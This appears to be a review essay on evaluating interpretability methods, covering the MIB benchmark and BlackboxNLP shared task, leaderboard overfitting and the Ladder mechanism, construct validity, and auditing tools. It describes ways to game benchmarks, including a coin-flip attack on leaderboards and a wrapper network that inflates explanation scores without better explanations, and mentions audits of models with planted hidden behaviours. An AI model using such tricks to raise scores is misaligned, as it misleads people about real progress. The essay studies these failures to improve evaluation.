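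This benchmark became a public competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organisers' report describes four entries and a new record on the benchmark, but concludes that helping people diagnose trojans reliably remains difficult. As in AuditBench, the answer key covers the behaviour but not the mechanism behind it.

### Why so few teams entered BlackboxNLP

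In the shared task, three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track, and one team submitted two methods to the variable track. Arad and colleagues count four teams, but eight of the nine members of the variable team also belonged to the team that submitted the circuit ensembles, so the entries came from three largely separate groups. One of these groups, which worked on edge selection, included two of the task's organisers.

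CASP doesn't let assessors compete in the categories they assess. This conflict of interest is less serious in BlackboxNLP because a program calculates the scores. Still, a rule like CASP's would have little downside if more teams took part.

| Contest | Entrants | What they submitted |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1992 | 25 groups | ranked documents |
| MUC, 1995 | 16 participants | names, linked phrases or completed forms |
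| DREAM, 2008 | 40 teams | predicted networks and measurements |
| DREAM5 network challenge, 2010 | 35 participants | ranked edges |
| CASP, 2024 | 110 groups | structures |
| BlackboxNLP, 2025 | 4 teams | ranked edges, circuits or alignment maps |

Comparing a first attempt with the sixteenth round of CASP is unfair, but the first TREC also had many more entrants than BlackboxNLP. Lack of time probably isn't the main reason for the difference. BlackboxNLP gave teams 11 weeks, from the call on 14 May to the deadline on 1 August, and the DREAM teams of 2008 had 13 weeks. The rules weren't especially demanding either, since teams could choose a subset of models and tasks, use the organisers' code, and describe their method in four pages.

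Limited computing power is a more likely obstacle. BlackboxNLP teams had to run language models, while DREAM teams could work from a table of measurements. The BlackboxNLP submissions were most complete for the smallest models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) notes that many machine learning methods now require more computing power than most academic groups have. Organisers could lend computing time, or publish stored activations and gradients so that teams could score edges without running the largest models.

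The older contests also rewarded participants more. DARPA paid some of the MUC participants, and everyone else had to enter the contest to attend the conference. CASP invites the teams with the best or most interesting methods to speak, and a journal publishes the results in a special issue. Of the US academics Rowe and colleagues surveyed, 84% believed that taking part in TREC as a graduate student improved job prospects. The MIB contest offers a four-page workshop report, which is a smaller reward, especially when researchers can publish a longer paper using MIB's public data without entering.

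A benchmark can succeed even if few people attend its event. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used TREC's test collections called them very important to their research, compared with 55% of those who had attended its workshops. Researchers are already using MIB without submitting to its private leaderboard, but they miss the hidden test, which is the part of the method that protects against postdiction.

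## How do methods overfit a benchmark, and what limits it?

Even with a hidden test set, a team can overfit a benchmark, raising its score without finding better explanations. This can happen in three ways. The team can submit so often that its best score partly reflects luck or what the team learned about the test items from earlier scores. It can develop a method that works on the benchmark's few tasks and models but fails elsewhere. Or it can find a way to raise the metric without changing the explanations.

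### Luck in the best of many scores

Suppose teams submit $k$ methods, all chosen before anyone has seen a test result, and the organisers measure each method's accuracy on $n$ items. A method's true accuracy is what it would score on an unlimited supply of similar items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine two standard results to limit the gap between the two. Hoeffding's inequality gives a chance of at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ that one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Any of the $k$ scores could be the wrong one, so the chance that at least one of them is off is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

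$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, all $k$ scores are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at least 95% of the time:

| Test items | 1 submission | 100 submissions | 10,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

MIB's private multiple-choice set has 50 questions. After 100 submissions, a method with a measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.80 could, in the worst case under the bound, have a true IIA of 0.51. In the earlier example of a team that searched 64 equally good locations, luck added about 14 points to the best score. That is half of what the bound allows, but still more than most of the differences between methods on MIB's leaderboard.

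The number of submissions, $k$, matters much less here than the number of items, because $k$ is inside a logarithm. Judging whether the top entry deserves its place requires counting everybody's submissions in $k$, not only the winner's.

The formula works for scores that average a number between 0 and 1 over the test items, as IIA does. It doesn't cover MIB's two circuit scores, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and circuit-model distance (CMD), which depend on ratios of average logit differences and have no fixed upper limit. For those, organisers could use the bootstrap, which involves drawing many new sets of prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the score varies between them.

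### Learning from earlier scores

The bound no longer holds once teams look at their scores before deciding what to submit next. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that needs no skill at the task. Take a test of 50 yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits 100 answer sheets filled in by coin flips, keeps those that score at least half, and answers each question by majority vote among the remaining sheets. The remaining sheets match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final sheet would score about 77%, although its true accuracy is 50%. On 1,000 questions it would score about 57%.

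Under this attack, the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. If the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, the organisers need 100 times as many test items to keep the error the same. If the submissions were fixed in advance, they would need only 1.6 times as many.

The attack would be harder to carry out on MIB, because the private prompts are hidden as well as the answers, and entrants submit a circuit or an alignment map instead of a list of answers. But ordinary tuning is a milder version of the attack. A team that keeps every change that raises its score and drops every change that lowers it will keep some changes that only suit those test items.

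Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder mechanism, which limits how much a leaderboard reveals about its test data. A team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.1, accuracy can rise at most ten times, so a team learns little about the test data however often it submits.

In a second version, the margin depends on how much the two submissions disagree, and equals $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. Suppose a team's best entry got 35 of 50 items right, and a new one gets 37 by fixing five mistakes and making three new ones. The gain of 0.04 is smaller than the margin of about 0.057, so the leaderboard still shows 70%. If the new entry instead fixes six mistakes and makes two new ones, the gain of 0.08 exceeds the margin and the leaderboard shows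 78%.

In a simulation with 4,000 test labels, the Ladder kept the attacker's false advantage small, while a standard leaderboard greatly overstated the attacker's accuracy. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this result. For 100 submissions and a 5% risk of exceeding the limit, the theorem limits the error to about 0.33 with 1,000 items. With 50 items the limit is about 0.95, which rules out almost nothing for a score between 0 and 1. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the guarantee by adding randomness, so that halving the guaranteed error takes about 5.7 times as many items instead of 8 times as many.

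*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a more aggressive attack that badly overfits the Ladder when the test set is small. The attack works because every score the Ladder releases is still an exact measurement on the hidden items. The paper proposes a fix, LadderBoot, which releases a bootstrap estimate instead. It also extends both mechanisms to metrics that aren't simple averages over items, an extension that CPR and CMD would need.

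### How much contestants overfit in practice

People rarely attack a leaderboard on purpose, and older studies of ordinary use are fairly reassuring. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, a photo collection long used to compare image classifiers. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and those with the best scores on the old set tended to lose the least. If overfitting from years of tuning on the old test set had caused the drop, the newest and best models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were probably slightly harder.

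Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 contests on the platform Kaggle. Contestants see a public score throughout, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. The researchers compared the public and final rankings and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". Blum and Hardt had earlier suggested a possible reason, which is that contestants who look only for clear improvements on their previous best are applying the Ladder's rule to themselves.

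One exception is a Kaggle contest, entered by nearly 2,000 people, to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle physics data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports a similar drop in a contest for search engines. The entry that ranked first on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on 45 private ones, on average over bootstrap samples. With so few private queries, the drop may be due to chance. Gaps between public and private scores, like those that *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots for several contests, can also arise because one set of items is harder than the other.

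Kaggle gives little reassurance about MIB's smallest test sets. Even with 3,600 public test items and 8,400 private ones, the Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt analysed had only two entries ranked second to tenth that differed significantly from the leader. The 2019 studies also describe contests between people, whereas in Pando an AI coding agent did the searching, and an agent can try far more variants than a person can.

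Newer evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about two standard errors above their true level. If they differed in quality, part of the top version's lead was real, but readers can't tell how much from the published score.

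Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and let each company test at most about three versions at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, so they have a stake in the rules. But the statistical argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and it applies to interpretability papers too. Researchers can run any number of variants on MIB's public test sets and report only one, and readers can't tell how many they ran.

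### Methods that fit only a few tasks and models

A private test set gives little protection against methods that are too narrow, because it uses the same tasks and models as the public set. MIB's private prompts for indirect object identification (IOI) have new names and objects, but they still test whether a method can explain how four known models choose between two names.

Path scoring, for example, did well on IOI in GPT-2 small but not in Qwen. Had the benchmark contained only GPT-2 small, the method would have looked like a success, and no number of extra GPT-2 prompts would have changed that. If a method's true accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{task}}$, and each of $T$ tasks has $n$ prompts, the standard error of its average is

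$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{Tn}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ is the standard deviation between prompts. As an illustration, let $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ be 15 percentage points and $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ 46, which is right for an accuracy of about 70%. Four tasks with 50 prompts each give a standard error of 8.2 points. Raising the number of prompts to 1,000 lowers it only to 7.5, whereas sixteen tasks with 50 prompts each would lower it to 4.1. The calculation also flatters real benchmarks, because it treats the tasks as a random sample of everything researchers want to explain. MIB's organisers chose two of the four tasks because earlier work had already studied them extensively.

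Fitting a method or model to a particular kind of test can raise its score substantially. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This doesn't show whether the model also improved at anything else. To find out, organisers have to test on something unlike the training data, which for interpretability means new tasks and new networks.

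### Higher scores for the same explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised scores on two benchmarks without improving any explanation. Both benchmarks evaluate explanations that highlight the important words in a text. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target.

ERASER, the older one, uses two scores. Let $f(x)$ be the model's confidence in its answer for the full text $x$, and let $e$ be the highlighted words. Then

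$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x).$$

Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence without the highlighted words. Sufficiency is high if those words alone keep the model confident. The two scores add up to at most 1.

A text with words missing looks different from an ordinary text, and Hsia and colleagues exploited that. They trained a second network to recognise whether an input was a full text, only the highlighted words, or only the rest. Full texts went to the original model as before. For highlighted words alone, the wrapper reported a confidence of 1, and for the remaining words it reported 0. The model's answers on full film reviews didn't change, and neither did the highlighted words, but the scores rose steeply:

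| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness, before | After | Sum of both scores, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME (effects of deleting words) | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

With the wrapper, randomly chosen words beat every honest method in the table.

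The other benchmark, EVAL-X, was designed to catch a different trick. A system could highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one, which would reveal the model's answer perfectly without explaining it. EVAL-X therefore uses a separate network, trained on texts with random words missing, to predict the right label from the highlighted words. This network should fail when only a full stop or comma is highlighted.

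Hsia and colleagues got past this check with a code made of ordinary words. They highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of the model's answer in the training data, without using any information about how the model had reached that answer. With ten words per review, the separate network was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the model itself. That is within the ten-point drop they allowed before counting a code as detected. With 100 words, the two were almost equally accurate.

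Entrants can't use the ERASER trick on MIB because the organisers run the network themselves, so nobody can put a wrapper around it. Something like the EVAL-X trick is a more realistic danger, because a flexible alignment map can supply the answer being tested for without finding it in the network. Another weakness is that circuits can raise CPR by outperforming the model, as MAttr's did.

Hsia and colleagues argue that people are supposed to optimise a benchmark's metric, so a good metric is one that nobody can raise within the rules without making real progress. This answers the objection that such tricks prove little because no honest researcher would submit them and a metric might still rank honest methods correctly. Their argument seems stronger for methods trained by gradient descent, because training can find a shortcut that no researcher intended. Distributed alignment search (DAS)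 may be an example, since it is trained on the same kind of swap that IIA counts, and CausalGym's control task removed most of its lead.

### Which protections MIB has

| Protection | What it limits | MIB |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test items | tuning on the test | yes, except for the city data |
| Newly generated test items | gradual leaks through scores | no, each task has one private set |
| Limit on submissions | luck and leaks | two a week |
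| Error bars | rankings based on noise | none in the shared task's results |
| Hidden models or tasks | narrow methods | no |
| Random baselines | high scores for empty explanations | circuit track only |
| Metric withheld from training | fitting the metric | no |

The shared task limited each team to 22 submissions over 11 weeks. For methods fixed in advance, cutting $k$ from 100 to 22 lowers the bound on 50 questions only from 0.29 to 0.26. The limit helps more against teams that learn from their scores. The coin-flip attack would reach about 64% with 22 submissions, compared with 77% with 100. But the leaderboard is still open, and a team that submits twice a week will pass 100 submissions within a year.

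New test items are a better defence, and a 2026 contest relies on them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the platform AIcrowd asked entrants to predict the average activation of each neuron in a randomly initialised network from its weights. The goal was to be more accurate than running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. During the first phase, the organisers scored entries on 50 public and 50 private networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question* explains that none of those scores count towards the prizes. Each team selects up to two entries, and the organisers run them on newly generated networks. They use statistical analysis to choose enough networks to separate entries that perform almost equally well.

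The second phase used wider networks with fewer layers, and the daily submission limit fell from 50 to 10, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Each phase's final networks still come from the same distribution as its earlier ones, so the contest guards against tuning to particular networks but not against methods that work only on random networks.

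MIB's organisers could easily copy part of this. The IOI, arithmetic and colour questions follow templates, so a program could generate thousands of new ones for each round, but people would have to write new school science questions. Hidden models are harder to add because MIB's entrants upload finished circuits and alignment maps, which they can't prepare for a network they haven't seen. Entrants would have to submit code instead, as they do in the ARC contest, and the organisers would have to pay to run it.

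Error bars would take almost no extra work. In their circuit tables, Arad and colleagues give one number per method and mark the best and second-best in each column. Suppose two alignment maps disagree on 10% of test items, which is five items on a 50-question test. Even if one map were right on all five, two equally good maps would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. On 1,000 questions, they would disagree on 100, and a split of 61 to 39, a gap of 2.2 points, would be significant at the usual 5% level. MIB's multiple-choice set is therefore too small to separate similar methods, whatever the submission rules are.

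To add a random-weights check to the variable track, the organisers would train each team's type of map on an untrained network and publish the resulting IIA beside the score from the trained network. Teams would also have to submit their training code.

Withholding a metric is the most direct protection against fitting it, but entrants can then fairly complain about being ranked by an unannounced standard, and outsiders can't check the metric for mistakes. Organisers could instead announce several metrics in advance, choose one at random for the ranking after the deadline, and publish the results for all of them. A circuit that scores well only when counterfactual activations replace those in the rest of the network would then be a risky entry, because the chosen metric might use a different replacement.

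Leaderboard rules don't apply to papers that use only MIB's public data, on which anyone can test as often as they like. The main check on those papers is independent replication. The BlackboxNLP (2026) workshop added a special track on the reproducibility and reliability of interpretability analyses, including a reproducibility challenge. MIB's baselines would be good candidates for the challenge, since other teams have struggled to reproduce the published scores.

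## Does a higher score mean a better explanation?

A benchmark that controls overfitting can still mislead, because its metric may measure something other than the quality of explanations. Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to test personality, which nobody can observe directly. They call what they want to measure a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies this idea to benchmarks for language models.

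The quality of an explanation is a construct too. Evidence about validity comes in several kinds:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example from interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Content | the test covers every important aspect of the construct | a circuit score covers which parts matter but leaves out what they compute |
| Convergent | different tests of one construct agree | two benchmarks put the same autoencoders in the same order |
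| Discriminant | the score doesn't respond to something else | a method scores low on a network with random weights |
| Criterion | the score agrees with a trusted standard | faithful circuits contain more of the true edges of an InterpBench network |
| Predictive | the score forecasts later success | high-scoring features help an auditor find a hidden behaviour |

### What the makers of 445 benchmarks did

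Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522, and human reviewers kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about each paper. Where two reviewers judged the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate.

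Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of a similar ability, and 16.0% used statistical tests or reported uncertainty.

The review ends by recommending that benchmark makers define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative test items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as an example. They consider it generally valid for school maths, but want more clarity when people interpret the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". Interpretability researchers make a similar leap if they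 conclude from a good circuit-model distance (CMD) on four tasks that a method explains language models well.

### Four views of a good explanation

The recommendation to define the phenomenon is the hardest one for interpretability, because researchers disagree about what makes an explanation good.

On one view, an explanation is good if it is causally faithful, meaning that it tracks the computation the model really uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "the non-negotiable scientific requirement", and MIB's scores are based on the same idea. Faithfulness can't be enough, though, since a complete copy of the network is perfectly faithful and explains nothing. The same work therefore also requires that people can inspect the explanation and that it holds across examples.

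Others judge an explanation by whether it helps somebody predict what the model will do on a changed input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use this standard in CHIVE, a system in which an AI agent investigates odd behaviour by editing prompts. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers, but in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to a and b. "The parameter names mislead Gemma" is a good explanation by this standard, although it doesn't describe anything inside the network.

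A third group judges explanations by how useful they are for a practical task. AuditBench measures this usefulness, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defends a version of this view in which explanations are models that people use for prediction, manipulation and control. But the ranking of explanations can change with the task and with the person or AI system doing it.

Finally, an explanation might be good because people understand it. Researchers can test this by measuring how much better people predict a model's behaviour with the explanation than without it. They shouldn't just ask people whether it is convincing. Barez and colleagues warn that current practice already rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

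Faithfulness seems the best construct to measure for mechanistic explanations. Such an explanation is a claim about a network's internals, and it can meet the other three standards while getting those internals wrong. Those standards are still good reasons for wanting an explanation, so a faithfulness score unrelated to any of them would be of little interest.

### Five dimensions and three standards

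Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every method on five dimensions instead of choosing one construct. They also propose reporting the results on all five, including the unfavourable ones.

| Dimension | Question | One of the proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the chosen components account for? | share of inputs where changing them has a meaningful effect |
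| Stability | Do findings survive a new random seed, setting or wording? | overlap between features from different seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | performance lost without them, and kept with them alone |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | gain in accuracy when people predict the model's behaviour |

Reporting several measures has much better content validity than reporting any single score, but some of the measures are hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy the same input bit, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A is sufficient for the right output, but its necessity score is 0 because B still works when A is removed. The low score is due to redundancy in the network, not a fault in the explanation.

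Another problem with the specificity score is that it depends on the number of control behaviours. The score divides a component's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and the controls. A component that affects all of them equally scores 0.5 with one control and 0.1 with nine, so specificity scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same controls. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas may be more suitable in some settings, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that human studies are slow and expensive.

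*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets standards for the claims themselves. A claim should be falsifiable (some experiment could prove it wrong), reproducible (it holds across runs and on new kinds of input) and predictive (it helps people anticipate failures).

Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that triggers the masculine form could then stand for "doctor", which would suggest bias, or for "male", which would not. Researchers can tell which by testing the model on sentences about women who are doctors or men who aren't, but not by testing it on data similar to the training data. Lee and colleagues think many current mechanistic claims don't meet their standards. They cite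 a "refusal" feature that researchers found in chat data but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false findings.

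*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Heat maps of these networks still look plausible, probes find information, autoencoders find features that seem interpretable, and, as Sutter and colleagues showed, flexible alignment maps reach high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A score that stays high on such networks has poor discriminant validity.

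The paper's remedy is a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies of it, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If three match it, $p$ is 4/21, or 0.19, and the finding is not significant.

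The paper tries this on three probing experiments with 100 randomised copies each:

| What the probe looks for | Trained network | Against a simple baseline | Against randomised copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment of film reviews | BERT | better at every layer | no layer significantly better |
| part of speech of each word | BERT | better | only the middle layers better |
| latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | much better | better by the final layers |

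In the location experiment, the randomised copies kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. A probe on those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and a probe on the embeddings after they had passed through random layers explained about 38%. A high probe score therefore reflects what the input contains as well as what the network computes, and only the difference between that score and the randomised copies' score is evidence of computation.

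Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything. The test takes little compute for probes, but a learned alignment map has to be retrained on every randomised copy.

The paper calls this test a low bar, and the test can't distinguish between explanations that all fit the trained network. In the example with A and B, a circuit of A alone, a circuit of B alone and a circuit of both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits makes this worse, because it eliminates the complete circuit and leaves a tie between the two incomplete ones. Another intervention helps. If the input is 1 and an experimenter sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1, but the circuit of A alone predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit of B alone.

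The paper therefore also asks researchers to state which interventions an explanation should cover, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They should then report the remaining error, the uncertainty and, if several explanations fit equally well, all of them.

### Scores that change when the test is repeated

A score that changes a lot when somebody repeats the test can't be a good measure of anything. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined this for automated interpretability scores, where one language model describes an autoencoder feature and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

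$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}.$$

For Pythia-160M, they drew new example texts from the same collection and scored the same features again. Reliability was 0.18 for a score based on picking out whole passages where the feature is active, and about zero for one based on predicting its activation at each token. Rewording the descriptions affected the scores much less, with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.86. By a standard result in test theory, a score's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.18 therefore limits the correlation to 0.42, even if the other measure is perfectly reliable.

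These choices also mattered more than the type of autoencoder. On Pythia, the random draw of texts accounted for 59% of the variance in the token-level score, and the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's automated interpretability test five times on one autoencoder and got a mean score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. The scores probably varied so little because SAEBench averages over many features, which cancels out most of the noise. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that averages were fairly stable, but the ten best features in one draw had almost no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. The automated score is therefore safer for comparing whole dictionaries than for choosing a feature to put in an explanation.

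### Agreement between benchmarks

*CE-Bench* offers direct evidence of convergent validity. On 48 autoencoders, its scores have a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's automated interpretability score, and the two benchmarks agree on the order of 77% of pairs of autoencoders, compared with 50% by chance. However, the CE-Bench formula was chosen partly to maximise this agreement. The original formula, which had a correlation of 0.55, added a score for how differently features respond to the two stories in a pair to a score for how far their response to the pair departs from the average over all story pairs. The final formula also subtracts a sparsity term, whose weight was tuned on the same 48 autoencoders.

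Tuning one weight probably inflated the result only a little, because an untuned weight of 1 already gave 0.68. The sparsity term is a bigger concern, because if sparser autoencoders do better on both benchmarks, the benchmarks will agree even if neither measures anything else. Comparing autoencoders of equal sparsity would show how much of the agreement doesn't depend on sparsity.

In a wider comparison, Chanin found that agreement between SAEBench measures depends on how different the autoencoders are. With two types at two levels of sparsity, the rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44. With four variants of a single type, the Matryoshka autoencoder, the average was 0.08, which is close to no agreement. On many measures, a different variant won with each of the three training seeds. Developers usually make this second kind of comparison, between an existing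 design and a small modification of it.

Circuit scores show a similar conflict, since MIB's strongest baseline on real models did poorly on InterpBench.

### Agreement with a known answer

Benchmarks can agree and all be wrong, so Chanin also tested three SAEBench measures against a known answer. He trained 35 autoencoders, each with room for 4,096 features, on artificial activations made by summing directions from a list of 16,384. An autoencoder's true quality is how closely the directions it learned match those on the list.

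One measure, sparse probing, tests how well a few features can detect a labelled concept. Its rank correlation with true quality was between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the dictionary had at least partial room for. Another measure, based on removing a classifier's reliance on gender, did much worse. Its correlation was 0.65 when the researcher set 10 features to zero, but −0.64 with 500 features, where better autoencoders tended to score lower. Even with 10 features, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

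A third measure, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether removing the features for one class damages only the classifier for that class. With 10 features, its correlation with true quality was about zero. At every setting Chanin lists, it tracked quality better on concepts the dictionaries were too small to learn than on those they should have learned, a clear failure of discriminant validity.

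Artificial activations may differ from real ones in ways that matter. The gender measure's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the artificial data. But Chanin found a matching fault in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, where scores on both measures fell during training when 500 features were removed. Taken literally, this would mean that training makes autoencoders worse. Developers who count how many of SAEBench's eight measures an autoencoder scores best on (five for the Matryoshka type) give these two measures the same weight as the sounder ones.

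For circuits in real models, the closest thing to a known answer is an analysis by human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared two automated systems with such analyses. One was an agent that made 6,382 tool calls over the study, and the other produced its explanations in one step. They performed about equally well, and neither consistently matched the human work. The paper describes several limitations of this kind of test. One risk is that the human analysis is incomplete, as the list of 26 heads may have been when ACDC returned extra ones. Published analyses may also be in a language model's training data, which would let the model score well from memory.

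### Forecasting practical success

Interpretability scores with good predictive validity would be highest for the most useful features. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They compared SAEBench's interpretability score with AxBench's steering score and found a Kendall correlation of 0.30. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so in about 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering.

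The correlation varied widely around this average. Among autoencoders with about 50 active features per token, it was 0.54. With about 520 it was −0.22, although with only 15 autoencoders in each group that could easily be chance. The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores by 52.5% on average compared with the best earlier selection method, and the link between interpretability and steering disappeared. So the interpretability score is a weak guide to which autoencoder to use for steering, and it doesn't help once the features are well chosen.

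Sheshadri and colleagues had the same problem when building AuditBench. Running a full investigation for every design choice would have taken too many resources, so they tuned their tools with a quick test of whether a tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Because of the tool-to-agent gap, a good result in such a test doesn't guarantee success in a full audit.

Success in an audit may not carry over to other tasks either. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE to test three tools that had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and a network that describes activations in prose. This test used natural behaviours, mostly from real user conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour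 if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less.

None of the tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result was the same with predictors from two other companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described how they were connected. When an edit changed the behaviour, the prose descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

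Planted behaviours may not explain the difference, because the tasks also differ. In an audit, the investigator has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas in CHIVE the predictor knows the behaviour and has to judge its cause. Running the CHIVE test on models with planted behaviours would show which of these two differences matters. The comparison also left out gradient attribution, the only kind of tool that consistently helped in Pando. It excluded activation patching because a predictor that can intervene could come close to running the experiment itself.

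More encouragingly, *Agentic-imodels* (2026) reports a strong correlation between interpretability scores and performance on later tasks. However, it studies models that AI agents use to interpret data, and its scores measure how well a language model can read those models. It does not test explanations of what happens inside a neural network.

### Is a flawed shared measure better than none?

Defenders of current benchmarks can reply that without a shared measure, researchers would go back to choosing their own test for each paper, and nobody could tell whether the field was improving. They can add that sharing a measure makes its faults easier to find. Chanin could audit SAEBench once and inform everyone who uses it, which would be impossible if each group had its own private score.

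The reply is right when the measure's errors are mostly random and the methods differ a lot. Even a measure with a Kendall correlation of 0.30 with true quality would order 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. More test items or training seeds would reduce the noise. Chanin's evidence suggests that SAEBench's better measures can rank autoencoders that are very different from each other.

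Most of SAEBench's measures are close to chance at picking the better of two small modifications of one design. They can be worse than having no measure if developers keep building on whichever variant happened to win. With 500 features removed, the gender measure is systematically wrong. It tends to score the worse autoencoder higher, so repeating the test more often would only make researchers more confident in the wrong order.
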